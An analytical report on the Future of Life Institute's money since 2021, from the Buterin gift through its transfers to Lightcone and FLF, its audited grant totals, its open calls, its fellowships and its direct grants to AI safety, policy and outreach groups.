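# The Future of Life Institute's grants since 2022 and the people who direct them

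## The Buterin gift and where the money is held

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, above all advanced AI, and gives grants to other organizations working on them. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. FLI made its first round of AI safety research grants that year and a second in 2018.

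FLI was small for its first seven years. US non-profits file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority, and the news organization ProPublica keeps a public database of these returns. Its page for FLI, *Future Of Life Institute*, lists contributions that add up to $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020. In 2020 FLI spent $469,000 and paid no salaries. Musk's gift is hard to find in the returns. Contributions for 2015 came to only $2.1 million, so most of his money must have arrived later or reached researchers by another route.

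In 2021 FLI recorded contributions of $670.5 million, about fifty times everything it had received before. Nearly all of it must have come from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, the creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a coin that began as an internet joke, had sent him half of their supply to promote it. He gave a large part of those tokens to FLI. He attached no conditions to the gift, though he has since criticized FLI's political activities.

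The $670.5 million is a book value, because charities record donated property at its market price on the day of the gift. FLI reported losses of $123.6 million on sales in 2021, which is unsurprising for a huge block of a volatile coin. That leaves about $547 million. Buterin has said that FLI realized about $500 million. FLI's tax returns are compatible with his figure, since they show a further $90.0 million in losses on sales in 2022, though some of that may have come from ordinary investments bought with the proceeds. In June 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants program, less than 4% of the sum it had booked.

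### From $537 million to $12 million in a year

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. Most of the drop came from spending. In its accounts covering 2022 and 2023, FLI reported expenses of $379.0 million for 2022, of which $372.7 million went to grants and $6.3 million to its own programs and administration. It also lost $150.8 million on investments that year, and received $4.4 million in interest and dividends and $21,898 in donations.

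The losses look smaller on FLI's 2022 Form 990 because revenue on the form includes only the $90.0 million that FLI lost on assets it sold. The other $60.8 million was unrealized, a fall in the market value of assets FLI had not sold. The form records unrealized losses as a separate adjustment to net assets, so it shows a deficit of $464.7 million, although FLI's net assets fell by $525.5 million.

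The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) shows little of this. It lists total expenditure of $4.4 million, excluding grants, and income of about $10,000. FLI said it had covered the difference "out of our endowment".

So who received the $372.7 million? Schedule I of Form 990 lists a charity's grants to US organizations, and several websites repackage these lists for fundraisers. Their dates are unreliable. On Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* a grant of $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and one of $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) both carry the year 2025. Both belong to 2022. Lightcone's own return for that year, which the data site Siviq reproduces line by line, has exactly $162,587,667 coming in from related organizations, and Cause IQ, another site built on tax returns, has exactly $25,025,000 coming in to FLF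 in the year to December 2022. (A related organization is a separate legal body that shares directors or executives with FLI.)

The years of the smaller grants must be inferred. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts five US grants in 2022 and four in 2023, and its percentages imply that the four came to about $8.9 million. Only one combination of four grants on Kindora's list matches that total, and it includes a further $6.5 million to Lightcone. That leaves five grants for 2022, totaling $191.8 million: the two large transfers and three others worth $4.2 million together.

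Roughly $180 million of the 2022 grants therefore has no named recipient. Unless the lists are incomplete, the money probably went abroad. Form 990 reports foreign grants on a separate schedule, by region. A payment into a donor-advised fund at a US charity would have appeared on Schedule I as a sixth grant, larger than the one to Lightcone. Such a fund is an account from which the donor recommends grants and the charity legally makes them. Lightcone's return also lists a related organization in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, with "grantmaking" as its main activity and no US tax number. It is the obvious candidate, but this is an inference from the lack of a named recipient, and FLI's accounts for the year do not settle it.

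### Lightcone, FLF and the donor-advised fund

The Lightcone Foundation (unconnected with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong) mainly held money from the start. It had no employees in 2022. Of the $162.6 million it received, $112.6 million was in publicly traded securities, so FLI had transferred much of its portfolio without selling it first. Lightcone made one grant that year, $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity in California. After a small investment loss, it held $147.7 million at the end of December: $129.5 million in public securities, $11.6 million in closely held companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds.

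Lightcone is legally a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to support another charity named in its governing documents. Those documents name FLF, which starts new organizations and large projects. They do not name FLI, but Lightcone may also fund others whose work serves FLF's mission, including FLI. FLF itself began with much less money, the $25.0 million from FLI and about $11,000 of investment income in its first year.

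Kindora also lists Lightcone's later grants, again with impossible dates. Two of them, $4.25 million and $21.05 million to FLI, exactly match the donated investments in FLI's audits for 2023 and 2024, so the list almost certainly covers those two years. Of the $46.0 million listed, FLI received $25.3 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $10.75 million. Nearly all the rest went to two more related organizations, the Improve the News Foundation ($8.0 million) and the Beneficial AI Foundation ($1.9 million).

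Kindora also lists what appear to be total assets of $174.4 million from Lightcone's latest tax return. If that figure is right, Lightcone had more at the end of this period than at the beginning, despite giving away $46.0 million. It would have needed about $66 million in investment gains or new gifts to do so.

The payments to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation affect any count of FLI's grants. Lightcone stated in its 2022 return that it had set up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the fund spends the money. FLI had already granted the same charity $10 million for work supporting FLI's own mission. That grant fits FLI's 2021 return, although Kindora dates it 2024. Using returns up to 2021, Intellispect counts $13.9 million in FLI grants since 2019, and FLI spent far too little in 2019 and 2020 to account for that total. With Lightcone's later payments,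 the charity had received about $30.8 million by the end of 2024, not counting a grant from FLI for specific projects.

Once money is in a donor-advised fund, the charity that holds it makes the grants and reports them on its own return, along with those it makes for other donors. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists sixteen grants to organizations, worth $8.6 million, under the heading "amount recommended". None matches a grant on FLI's own Schedule I for 2023, probably because they came from such a fund. "Recommended" is the usual word for what a donor does with a donor-advised fund, and the fund in California most likely paid them.

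### 2025 as a worked example

FLI began 2025 with net assets of $5.1 million and only $440,000 in cash. During the year, according to its *Financial Statements*, it received $45,197,838 from Lightcone and $36,821 from all other donors combined. It also earned $152,000 in interest. The auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of revenue and that FLI had done no fundraising.

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025. It gave $26.7 million in grants to charities and spent $17.6 million on its other programs, where the largest items were marketing and communications ($5.8 million) and payroll ($4.5 million). The remaining $1.9 million went to management and general costs. Spending exceeded income by about $0.8 million, and FLI finished the year with total assets of $5.7 million and net assets of $4.3 million. At that rate, the net assets would last about five weeks.

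An organization in that position has little endowment on its own books. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on the current version of its *Finances* page that part of Buterin's gift "serves as an endowment", and that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the difference between its income and its spending in 2025. In accounting, an endowment in the strict sense is money that a donor requires a charity to keep invested. Funds functioning as an endowment are money that the charity's board has chosen to treat that way, and the board can change its mind. FLI's balance sheet shows no donor-restricted money, and according to Siviq's data from its 2024 return, FLI answered no when asked whether it held endowments of either kind.

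The two accounts are consistent only if "our funds" means Lightcone's funds. The website treats Lightcone's $45.2 million as a reserve that FLI draws on, not as income. The audit records it as a contribution from a separate legal body, and it makes up almost all of FLI's income. The audit is the better guide to what FLI owns, but the website may well better reflect how FLI's directors think about the money, since several of them also sit on Lightcone's board.

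A grant applicant can learn almost nothing from FLI's balance sheet about how much FLI can afford to give. Lightcone's balance sheet is the relevant one, and if the $174.4 million figure is correct, the 2025 transfer alone equaled about a quarter of that amount.

### Grants by year

The following totals come from the Future of Life Institute's audits. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are from its *Audited Financial Statements* for those years.

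| Year | Grants to charities | Total spending | Grants as a share of spending | Received from Lightcone | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $16.3 million | 56% | $4.25 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $17.4 million | 42% | $21.05 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | $46.2 million | 58% | $45.2 million | $4.3 million |

The $9.2 million in the first row, for 2023, is a poor measure of what independent organizations received at FLI's direction that year. Of that total, $6.5 million was the further grant to Lightcone and $2.1 million went to Improve the News, which left less than $0.6 million for everyone else. Lightcone also sent FLI $4.25 million that year, so some of the money may have made a round trip. The sixteen grants in the annual report appear to have come from outside FLI's accounts. FLI's own grants to outsiders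 rose between 2023 and 2024, even though the total in the table fell.

FLI's own figures for 2024 also differ. An earlier version of its *Finances* page put grants at 49% of that year's spending, while the audit implies 42%. FLI marked the page's percentages as approximate and unaudited, but a separate line in the audit, $1.19 million for "contracts and awards", explains the gap. Adding it to the $7.26 million of grants gives $8.45 million, or 49% of spending.

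The 2024 tax return helps show what was in that line. It includes $990,295 of "grant service contracts", which suggests that FLI paid contractors for work under its grants program. The remaining $195,000 seems to have been prizes and similar awards, which the return counts as grants but the audit does not.

FLI had used the broader definition before. Its first published accounts for 2023 listed $9.86 million in grants, and the next year's audit lowered the figure to $9.20 million. The $658,000 difference equals the amount the later audit lists under contracts and awards for 2023. For 2025, the website uses the audit's narrower definition. Under the broader one, grants would have been 62% of spending that year instead of 58%.

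## Open calls for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not accept unsolicited requests for money, according to its *Grantmaking work*. An organization that wants a grant has to wait for FLI to approach it or publish a call for proposals, which invites applications on a theme FLI has chosen. For the 2022 call, FLI announced a $3 million program on the effects of nuclear war and made ten grants.

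The calls since then have concerned AI. The two main ones offered up to $4 million in 2024 for work against power concentration (the gathering of economic, political or informational control in a few hands) and up to $5 million in 2025 for organizing and educating the public. The open calls are the most visible part of FLI's grantmaking but probably not the largest, since the combined maximum of $9 million is about a third of what FLI granted in 2025.

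### From letter of intent to payment

Applicants to the 2025 call first submitted a letter of intent rather than a full application. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, the letter was due on February 4, 2025. It contained contact details and three statements of at most 200 words each, on the project, its expected impact and the applicant's track record. Applications had to be in English but could come from any country, as long as a university or other non-profit would receive the money. An applicant without such an institution could use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers a grant for someone else's project.

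FLI promised to tell applicants by February 24 whether it wanted a full proposal. Those it invited had until March 17 to send up to eight single-spaced pages, a detailed budget, CVs for the senior staff and the name of the tax-exempt organization that would receive the grant. FLI expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000, for up to three years. It capped overhead, the share an institution keeps for its own administration, at 15%, which is low for an American research university.

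FLI said that outside experts would review the letters and proposals confidentially and that it planned to decide in June. It named two criteria, relevance and expected impact, but did not say how much each would count.

For three-year awards, FLI committed itself only to the first year's money. Later payments depended on satisfactory progress, which grantees had to show in timely reports. This limited FLI's losses on projects that went badly, but it made hiring someone for the full three years risky for a small organization.

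FLI reserved the right to pay a grant directly or through a donor-advised fund or another funding partner. For the 2024 call, it added that the institution holding the donor-advised fund would do its own checks on the recipient. Foreign organizations might also need an equivalency determination, which establishes whether they are comparable to a US public charity.

The 2024 call had no letter of intent, so every applicant had to write a full eight-page proposal for one of two rounds of review. A panel would then rank the proposals and adjust budgets if necessary. The first round began on July 30. The Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, *New $4 million grants program!*, gives September 15 as the date of the second, but the program page gives October 31, so the institute seems to have extended the deadline. The 2025 procedure required less work from applicants with little chance,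 who wrote 600 words instead of eight pages.

### Power concentration

In *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, its case for the 2024 call, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines power broadly, as owning a decisive share of the world's money, labor or materials, controlling what people see and hear, or holding political authority. FLI expects AI to put all of these into fewer hands and describes several possible outcomes. A government could use AI to watch its citizens and manipulate public debate until democracy collapsed. A few companies could become more powerful than elected governments, with entire industries depending on them. Or an AI system capable of running much of the economy and politics for its owners could do so for itself, leaving no human in charge.

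People in AI safety usually call that last outcome loss of control. By treating it as a kind of power concentration, FLI narrowed the remedies it would accept. It said it would probably reject any project likely to transfer power from people to AI systems, even if the project spread that power among many systems.

FLI also thinks that open-sourcing AI models, or releasing them for anyone to download and modify, is not enough to remedy the concentration of power. Open release lets outsiders use a powerful model without depending on its maker. But FLI argued that the leading technology companies amassed their power even though most core technology products had open-source alternatives, and that the benefits of open projects often still go to whoever has the most resources. Open source may make some companies less dependent on others without giving the general public more power.

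The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Open source did not prevent concentration, but the same companies might have become even more dominant without it. FLI did invite research on when open source has reduced concentration and when it has increased it. Its other suggestions included publicly controlled AI, AI assistants loyal to their individual users, and ways to redistribute income if human labor loses its value.

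FLI also gave a shorter list of proposals it considered unpromising. It did not want projects that equated "democratization" with making AI capabilities widely available, or that dismissed the rapid growth in those capabilities, the need for safety, or technical facts such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. It also discouraged proposals that had little to do with AI or that did more of what regulators and campaigners already do against concentration. An advocate of unrestricted open release would have had trouble winning a grant, so any research on open source that the call funded was likely to start from FLI's own premises about risk.

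FLI made 13 awards and published summaries of nine of them. Two went to journalism. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers, received $315,975, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, the control of information and military systems. CalMatters and The Markup, two non-profit newsrooms that work together, proposed to investigate who controls AI development and to extend Digital Democracy, their tools for following legislation, to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. Investigative reporting is a long-established check on power, so it doesn't fit well with FLI's request for something new, though a database of AI lobbying would be a more specific contribution.

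The technical grants include the largest known award in the call, $1,661,750 to OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. AI companies typically copy the data they need, and a publisher or research institute that objects can sue or block access but has no good way to sell its data on its own terms. OpenMined planned to demonstrate a "federated" system, in which data owners keep their data, process each query on their own machines, decide which uses to allow and receive a payment per query. If it worked at scale, some of the value that AI companies now capture would go to the people who supply their data. But the system gives owners bargaining power only over material that AI companies cannot get elsewhere and have not already copied.

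The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) confirms the sum, which is more than three times the $500,000 at the top of the range that FLI had told applicants to expect. The range was not a formal cap, and FLI had warned that larger requests would need more detail. The award equals 42% of the program's maximum budget of $4 million. If FLI stayed within that budget, the other twelve recipients shared at most $2.34 million, an average of under $195,000 each. Applicants who limited their requests to $500,000 because of the published range may have asked for much less than FLI was prepared to give a project it liked.

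Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, proposed to simulate social settings, such as social media discussions before an election, and use them to test defenses against manipulation by AI. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, proposed to work on the problem FLI had raised about open source, which is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can remove its safeguards with a modest amount of further training. The center planned to use FLI's money to run its own call for proposals for research on safeguards that survive such tampering.

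The remaining summaries cover law, policy and forecasting. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, planned to work with the Institute for Law & AI on a framework for antitrust cases involving AI companies. US agencies have little guidance on how to weigh competition against national security in such cases, and an AI company under investigation has an interest in arguing that breaking it up would help China. Formation Research proposed to forecast "lock-in", meaning a power structure becoming fixed for a very long time, and to build a test of how much an AI system adds to that risk. Another team planned an index of how AI contributes to power concentration under different types of government, including mature democracies. The last of the nine projects reviews laws and programs on AI-enabled mass surveillance, drawing on research into terrorism and emergency powers.

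A further $350,000 probably belongs to this call. FLI published its page *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) on July 9, one day after its pages on the *Bulletin* and OpenMined grants, but did not describe the project.

### Unions, parents, churches and protesters

In its 2025 call on "multistakeholder engagement", FLI wanted to pay for organizing, either within particular groups (professional, religious, demographic) or among the general public. Very little of the call was for the conferences the term usually brings to mind, where governments, companies and civil society discuss the rules for a technology.

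FLI argued that the debate about advanced AI had remained "something of a closed shop" of technology executives, policymakers and think tanks. Many lawmakers, it said, understood the risks in the abstract but did not believe that their voters cared, and the industry was lobbying hard against action. Polls showed that the public was worried, but it was not organized, so FLI would fund people who knew how to organize it.

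The argument depends on whether organized pressure would move lawmakers, and FLI left applicants to make that case. It asked for evidence from earlier campaigns, clear timelines and measurable goals, and it strongly preferred projects with professional organizers. Its examples of suitable projects included large protests, provided that the organizers had good reason to expect success. FLI's general rules bar funding for anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. The 2024 call had allowed requests for general support, which an organization may spend on any of its work, but such requests were now unlikely to succeed. FLI also discouraged projects that were overly partisan or dismissive of the risks from increasingly powerful AI.

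FLI funded 14 projects, several of which concern people at work. Blueprint for Free Speech received a grant to mobilize trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI, according to *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a copy of the call on the grant-search site Granted AI. The unions include IG Metall, which represents German metalworkers, and ADEDY, the Greek civil servants' confederation. Another grant pays for work with labor unions through Talk to the City, a software platform. The recipient is probably the AI Objectives Institute, a research non-profit. FLI had already given it $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023). The National Association of Voice Actors received support for a global summit on AI and creative work. AI-generated speech directly threatens its members'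 livelihoods. The Catalyst Project trains university students, and workers in fields that AI is disrupting, to build their own networks.

Other grants fund outreach to parents, religious communities and young people. "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" investigates parents' concerns about how children use AI, produces safety resources and presses legislators and companies to act. IST, which also received a grant from the power concentration call, joined with the group AI and Faith to write educational materials for religious communities. Another project surveys Buddhist organizations to find out which might be interested in AI safety. The Young People's Alliance Education Fund received a grant for a bipartisan, youth-led framework on AI and a coalition to support it.

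Three grants, the closest to FLI's own politics, went to campaigns aimed at the public. One supports efforts to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and to "normalize" an international moratorium on AI scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Normalizing a moratorium presumably means getting people used to the idea before any government has to vote on it. Another grant is for raising awareness of the strategic risks of superhuman AI. The third went to PauseAI US, a protest and advocacy group led by Holly Elmore, for spreading the message that nobody should build powerful AI systems "until we know how to keep them safe". The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) puts that grant at $200,000, in the lower half of the expected range. FLI is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month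 pause in advanced AI development, so it was using these grants to build support for a position it already held.

The last three projects are more conventional policy work. The Economic Security Project, a US advocacy group, planned to challenge the dominance of large technology companies in Sacramento, California's capital, through coalition building and selected policy fights. A second grant supports an "AI Corporate Accountability Hub". International Nuclear Heuristics Research (INHR) received a grant for a dialogue between the United States, China and the European Union, meant to produce recommendations on military AI safety. The dialogue is the only project of the 14 that resembles multistakeholder engagement in the usual sense, and it has the weakest connection to the grassroots work FLI had asked for.

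FLI had promised to consider applicants from across the political spectrum. In its summaries, it mentions unions, a campaign against Big Tech and one explicitly bipartisan project, but no conservative group. Religious communities may be the exception in practice, since many of their members are conservative, and FLI soon opened a separate call for them.

### Smaller schemes

The call for religious projects closed on February 2, 2026. It offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for up to three years, according to an AI-generated listing on an effective altruism site, *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges Posed by the AGI Race*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms human experts across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Applicants had to identify moral "red lines" for AI and show that they could have an effect within a year. The minimum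 grant was lower than in the 2025 program, which made smaller projects eligible.

In 2024 FLI ran two calls for much smaller research grants of $15,000 each, which researchers could spend as they saw fit. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) argues that companies justify the race to build more powerful AI partly by promising that it will end poverty or solve climate change, but that nobody has shown which kinds of AI those benefits require. The first call therefore asked for papers that assessed AI's effect so far on one target from the United Nations' development goals on poverty, health, energy or climate, and projected that effect to 2030. The second asked researchers to design a global institution that could keep the world stable with no AGI projects, with exactly one, or with several under supervision. According to Jones, FLI hoped to counter the common assumption that global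 governance of AGI is impossible.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 winners from 130 entrants in 39 countries, at a total cost of $240,000. Ten worked on the development goals. Four of these, at institutions in Nigeria, South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, studied health, including two that studied maternal mortality. The other six covered poverty and climate, and none had energy as its stated subject.

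The six institutional designs ranged from a "Fair Trade AI" mechanism to a network of publicly funded laboratories. José Villalobos Ruiz worked on a treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI, whose goals conflict with human interests. Joel Christoph of the European University Institute preferred a world with a single AGI project. According to Granted AI, he proposed a UN organization with a mandate to enforce a moratorium. It would be open to every country, and the major AI powers would have guaranteed seats on its executive council, much like the permanent members of the Security Council. One difficulty is that these powers would have the most to lose from strict enforcement.

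FLI also funds popular media. Its Digital Media Accelerator supports people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI risk, preferably those who already have an audience and will cover the subject regularly. FLI takes applications on a rolling basis, though it warned in *Digital Media Accelerator* that reviews were taking longer than normal. A 2024 contest, Superintelligence Imagined, offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative work on the dangers of superintelligence.

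The fellowships are for individuals at the start of a research career. Since 2021, FLI has offered PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in technical AI safety, named after Vitalik Buterin. It added a PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance in 2024. According to Granted AI, the technical PhD fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees, with a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. FLI also reimburses shortlisted applicants for the fees they paid to apply to up to five PhD programs.

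Fellows pledge to donate half of their pay if they join a company racing to build AGI within two years. The pledge discourages them from working for the companies FLI campaigns against but does not forbid it. The last application deadlines were in November 2025 for the PhD fellowships and January 2026 for the postdoctoral fellowship. In late November 2026, FLI was not accepting applications for any of them, and its grants page listed no open programs.

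## Direct grants to other organizations

FLI also makes direct grants outside its open calls, to organizations it chooses itself. It does not accept unsolicited requests, so an organization can get a direct grant only if FLI approaches it or another funder's process brings it to FLI's attention. Some of these grants are what FLI calls collaborations, in which it pays another organization to work on one of FLI's own projects and FLI staff stay closely involved. FLI has funded films about autonomous weapons this way.

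FLI's collaborations are hard to tell apart from its ordinary grants. In 2024 FLI published an open letter on "long-view leadership" with The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. It also gave The Elders a grant for a project of the same name, according to FLI's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). Encode, a youth organization that received general support that year, was also an ally in FLI's Campaign to Ban Deepfakes.

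FLI's yearly lists of direct grants include 16 for 2023, six for 2024 and eight for 2025. FLI posted the 2024 list on February 1, 2025 and the 2025 list on July 17, 2026, according to its *Archives*. On all three pages, *2023 Grants*, *2024 Grants* and *2025 Grants*, FLI writes that it "highlights some" of that year's grants, so an organization missing from a list may still have received money.

### The 2023 list

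The 16 grants for 2023 listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) add up to $8,588,000. More than half, $4.62 million, went to six organizations for technical research on AI safety. FAR AI received the most, $1,858,000 in general support, for research that is too large for universities to lead and too unprofitable for companies. The Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for a new team that was building tests of what advanced models can do. One aim was to give AI companies measurable standards they could commit to.

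The other technical grants were smaller. Redwood Research received $500,000, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley received $481,000 through a charity that supports university groups. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, received $358,000. It argued that people should supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning and not just its final answers. The Center for AI Safety received $22,000.

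About $2.0 million went to policy organizations. The largest grants were $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and $600,000 to a program at the University of California, Berkeley, that trains graduate students in AI policy. The rest went to The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. The Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk from AI. It was the only grant on the list with messaging as a stated purpose.

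The remaining $1.5 million went to five projects. They included a University of Chicago laboratory that hoped to offer a minor in existential risk, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which wanted the public's values to guide AI governance.

FLI found at least one of these recipients through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds for several funders at once. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* traces FLI's $162,000 grant to AI Impacts, a forecasting group, to a 2023 SFF round in which Jaan Tallinn added $179,000 of his own. Organizations apply to SFF, so they could seek FLI's money through its rounds when FLI had no suitable call open.

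Other grants on the list may have the same origin. One gave an established research center $22,000 for general support, an unusual amount of the kind that SFF's method often produces. In a later round, SFF recommended that FLI give the same center $21,000.

### The 2024 and 2025 lists

The annual report for 2024 gives an amount for each of that year's six grants. For 2025, the Future of Life Institute published amounts on separate pages, and the figures below come from six of those pages: *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), *Institute for Family Studies*, *Bureau of Investigative Journalism*, *Foresight Institute*, *Faith Matters Foundation* and *Talos Network*.

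| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | $1,850,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Federation of American Scientists | $1,500,000 | AI and global security |
| 2024 | The Elders | $294,160 | Long-view leadership |
| 2024 | Encode | $250,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Tarbell | $150,000 | Grants to journalists reporting on harms from AI |
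| 2024 | University of Virginia | $109,564 | Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI |
| 2025 | IASEAI | $1,950,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" |
| 2025 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | $487,000 | "Unmasking AI" |
| 2025 | Foresight Institute | $485,000 | Hopeful visions of the future to guide technology |
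| 2025 | Faith Matters Foundation | $174,000 | Latter-day Saint perspectives on AI |
| 2025 | Talos Network | $129,000 | Fellowships for careers in European AI policy |
| 2025 | CARMA | Unknown | General support |
| 2025 | HITRECORD | Unknown | Film, television and online content about AI |

IASEAI, a non-profit that promotes research, works on policy and tries to build a community around safe AI, received $3.8 million over the two years, almost half the total for grants with published amounts on the two lists. Both grants were for general support, so IASEAI could decide how to spend the money.

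The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, received its grant for an 18-month project. It planned to bring together security and technology experts to study how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity, and to advise policymakers on the results.

Several 2025 recipients have audiences that AI safety groups rarely reach. The Institute for Family Studies works on marriage, parenting and child well-being, which gives FLI a way to reach social conservatives. None of the projects FLI described from its 2025 open call was explicitly aimed at that group.

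Faith Matters used its grant to start Organized Intelligence, an initiative that planned a first gathering of scholars, technologists and religious leaders in Salt Lake City. Faith Matters presents the project in *Organized Intelligence* as a forum for Latter-day Saints. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes it more broadly on its 2025 list, as "faith-informed" and open to "global voices". FLI later supported the conference again through its call for religious projects, along with a new multifaith AI council in Utah.

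The Bureau of Investigative Journalism is using its grant to examine relations between large technology companies and governments, among other subjects. FLI says it has no editorial control over the reporting. But the project's stated goals include changes in AI regulation, so FLI had some influence over the work's direction by choosing to fund it.

CARMA does research and advocacy on the risks of transformative AI. Its founder, Richard Mallah, also works part-time for FLI, according to CARMA's *Our Team* page.

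### Chips with built-in guarantees

In the second half of 2024, FLI joined another SFF round, this time for research on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a flexHEG as an extra processor on an AI chip that can be used to make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. For example, two rival countries could agree to limit the training of powerful models, and each could check that the other was complying without seeing its data or code. One recipient from FLI's 2025 open call wants to normalize an international moratorium on AI scaling, which would need some such method of verification.

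FLI expected to contribute $1 million of the $4.1 million in the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Tallinn put in $2.7 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. Four recommenders, including Mallah, assessed the applications, estimating for each applicant how much good additional money would do at different levels of funding. Each funder then decided how much weight to give each recommender. Software simulated many ways of delegating the money, and the funders could adjust the results before setting final amounts. The method favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find merely acceptable.

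FLI's $1 million was to go entirely to universities and non-profits:

- University of Southern California: $493,000
- Oregon State University: $254,000
- Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst: $209,000 between them
- Mila: $23,000
- Center for AI Safety: $21,000

Tallinn gave nothing to these five and put all his money into three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec. Legal limits probably explain the split more than preference does. FLI's open calls also require a university or other non-profit to receive the money, while an individual can fund a company freely. FLI's share therefore paid for academic work on the idea, and most of the money for companies came from Tallinn.

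### Research, persuasion and new audiences

The three lists suggest that FLI moved its money from research to persuasion. Technical safety research received 54% of the 2023 total, and the 2024 and 2025 lists contain no grant to a technical safety laboratory. Encode, Tarbell and The Elders, which mainly try to inform or persuade the public and politicians, received 17% of the 2024 total. In 2025, the Institute for Family Studies, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Faith Matters received 32% of the known amounts, and including HITRECORD's grant would raise the share devoted to reaching the public.

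However, research declined less than it appears from FLI's lists. FLI left the chip round off its 2024 list, and its tax return for that year includes another $365,000 for CHAI. With the chip round and the unlisted direct grants added, technical research received about 23% of FLI's known direct grants in 2024. The largest known award from the power concentration call, to OpenMined, was also for technical work.

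The 2023 list is also a doubtful baseline. If much of it came from SFF rounds, it partly reflects the preferences of SFF's recommenders, who chose among organizations that had applied. FLI listed its 2024 SFF grants separately, so part of the apparent change may come from how FLI found recipients and compiled its lists.

FLI appears to have sought new audiences in 2025. Its 2023 and 2024 lists include no religious or family organizations, but in 2025 it funded both kinds through direct grants and its open call. It is much less clear whether research lost money as a result, because the known amounts on the 2025 list total $3.8 million, only 14% of what FLI granted that year.

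### Published grants and audited totals

Adding the open calls and the chip round to the lists gives a rough test of how complete the public record is. The figures below assume that FLI spent each call's full budget.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed direct grants | $4.15 million | $3.78 million, plus two unknown amounts |
| Chip round | $1.00 million | None |
| Open calls | Up to $4.24 million | Up to $5.00 million |
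| Published total | Up to $9.39 million | Up to $8.78 million, plus two unknown amounts |
| Grants in the audit | $7.26 million | $26.72 million |

The grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published for 2024 total more than it reported spending, mainly because of timing. FLI records a grant as an expense when it makes an unconditional promise to pay. If the grant has conditions, FLI waits until the recipient has substantially met them. On its 2024 tax return, FLI lists $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, half of the announced grant, and $1.5 million of IASEAI's $1.85 million. It does not name any of the universities in the chip round as recipients.

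Combining the two years removes most of this problem. FLI published at most $18.2 million in grants, excluding those to CARMA and HITRECORD, while the audits report $34.0 million. The gap is therefore $15.8 million, less whatever CARMA and HITRECORD received. It could be larger, since some of the announced awards run for three years and FLI may have paid others through a donor-advised fund.

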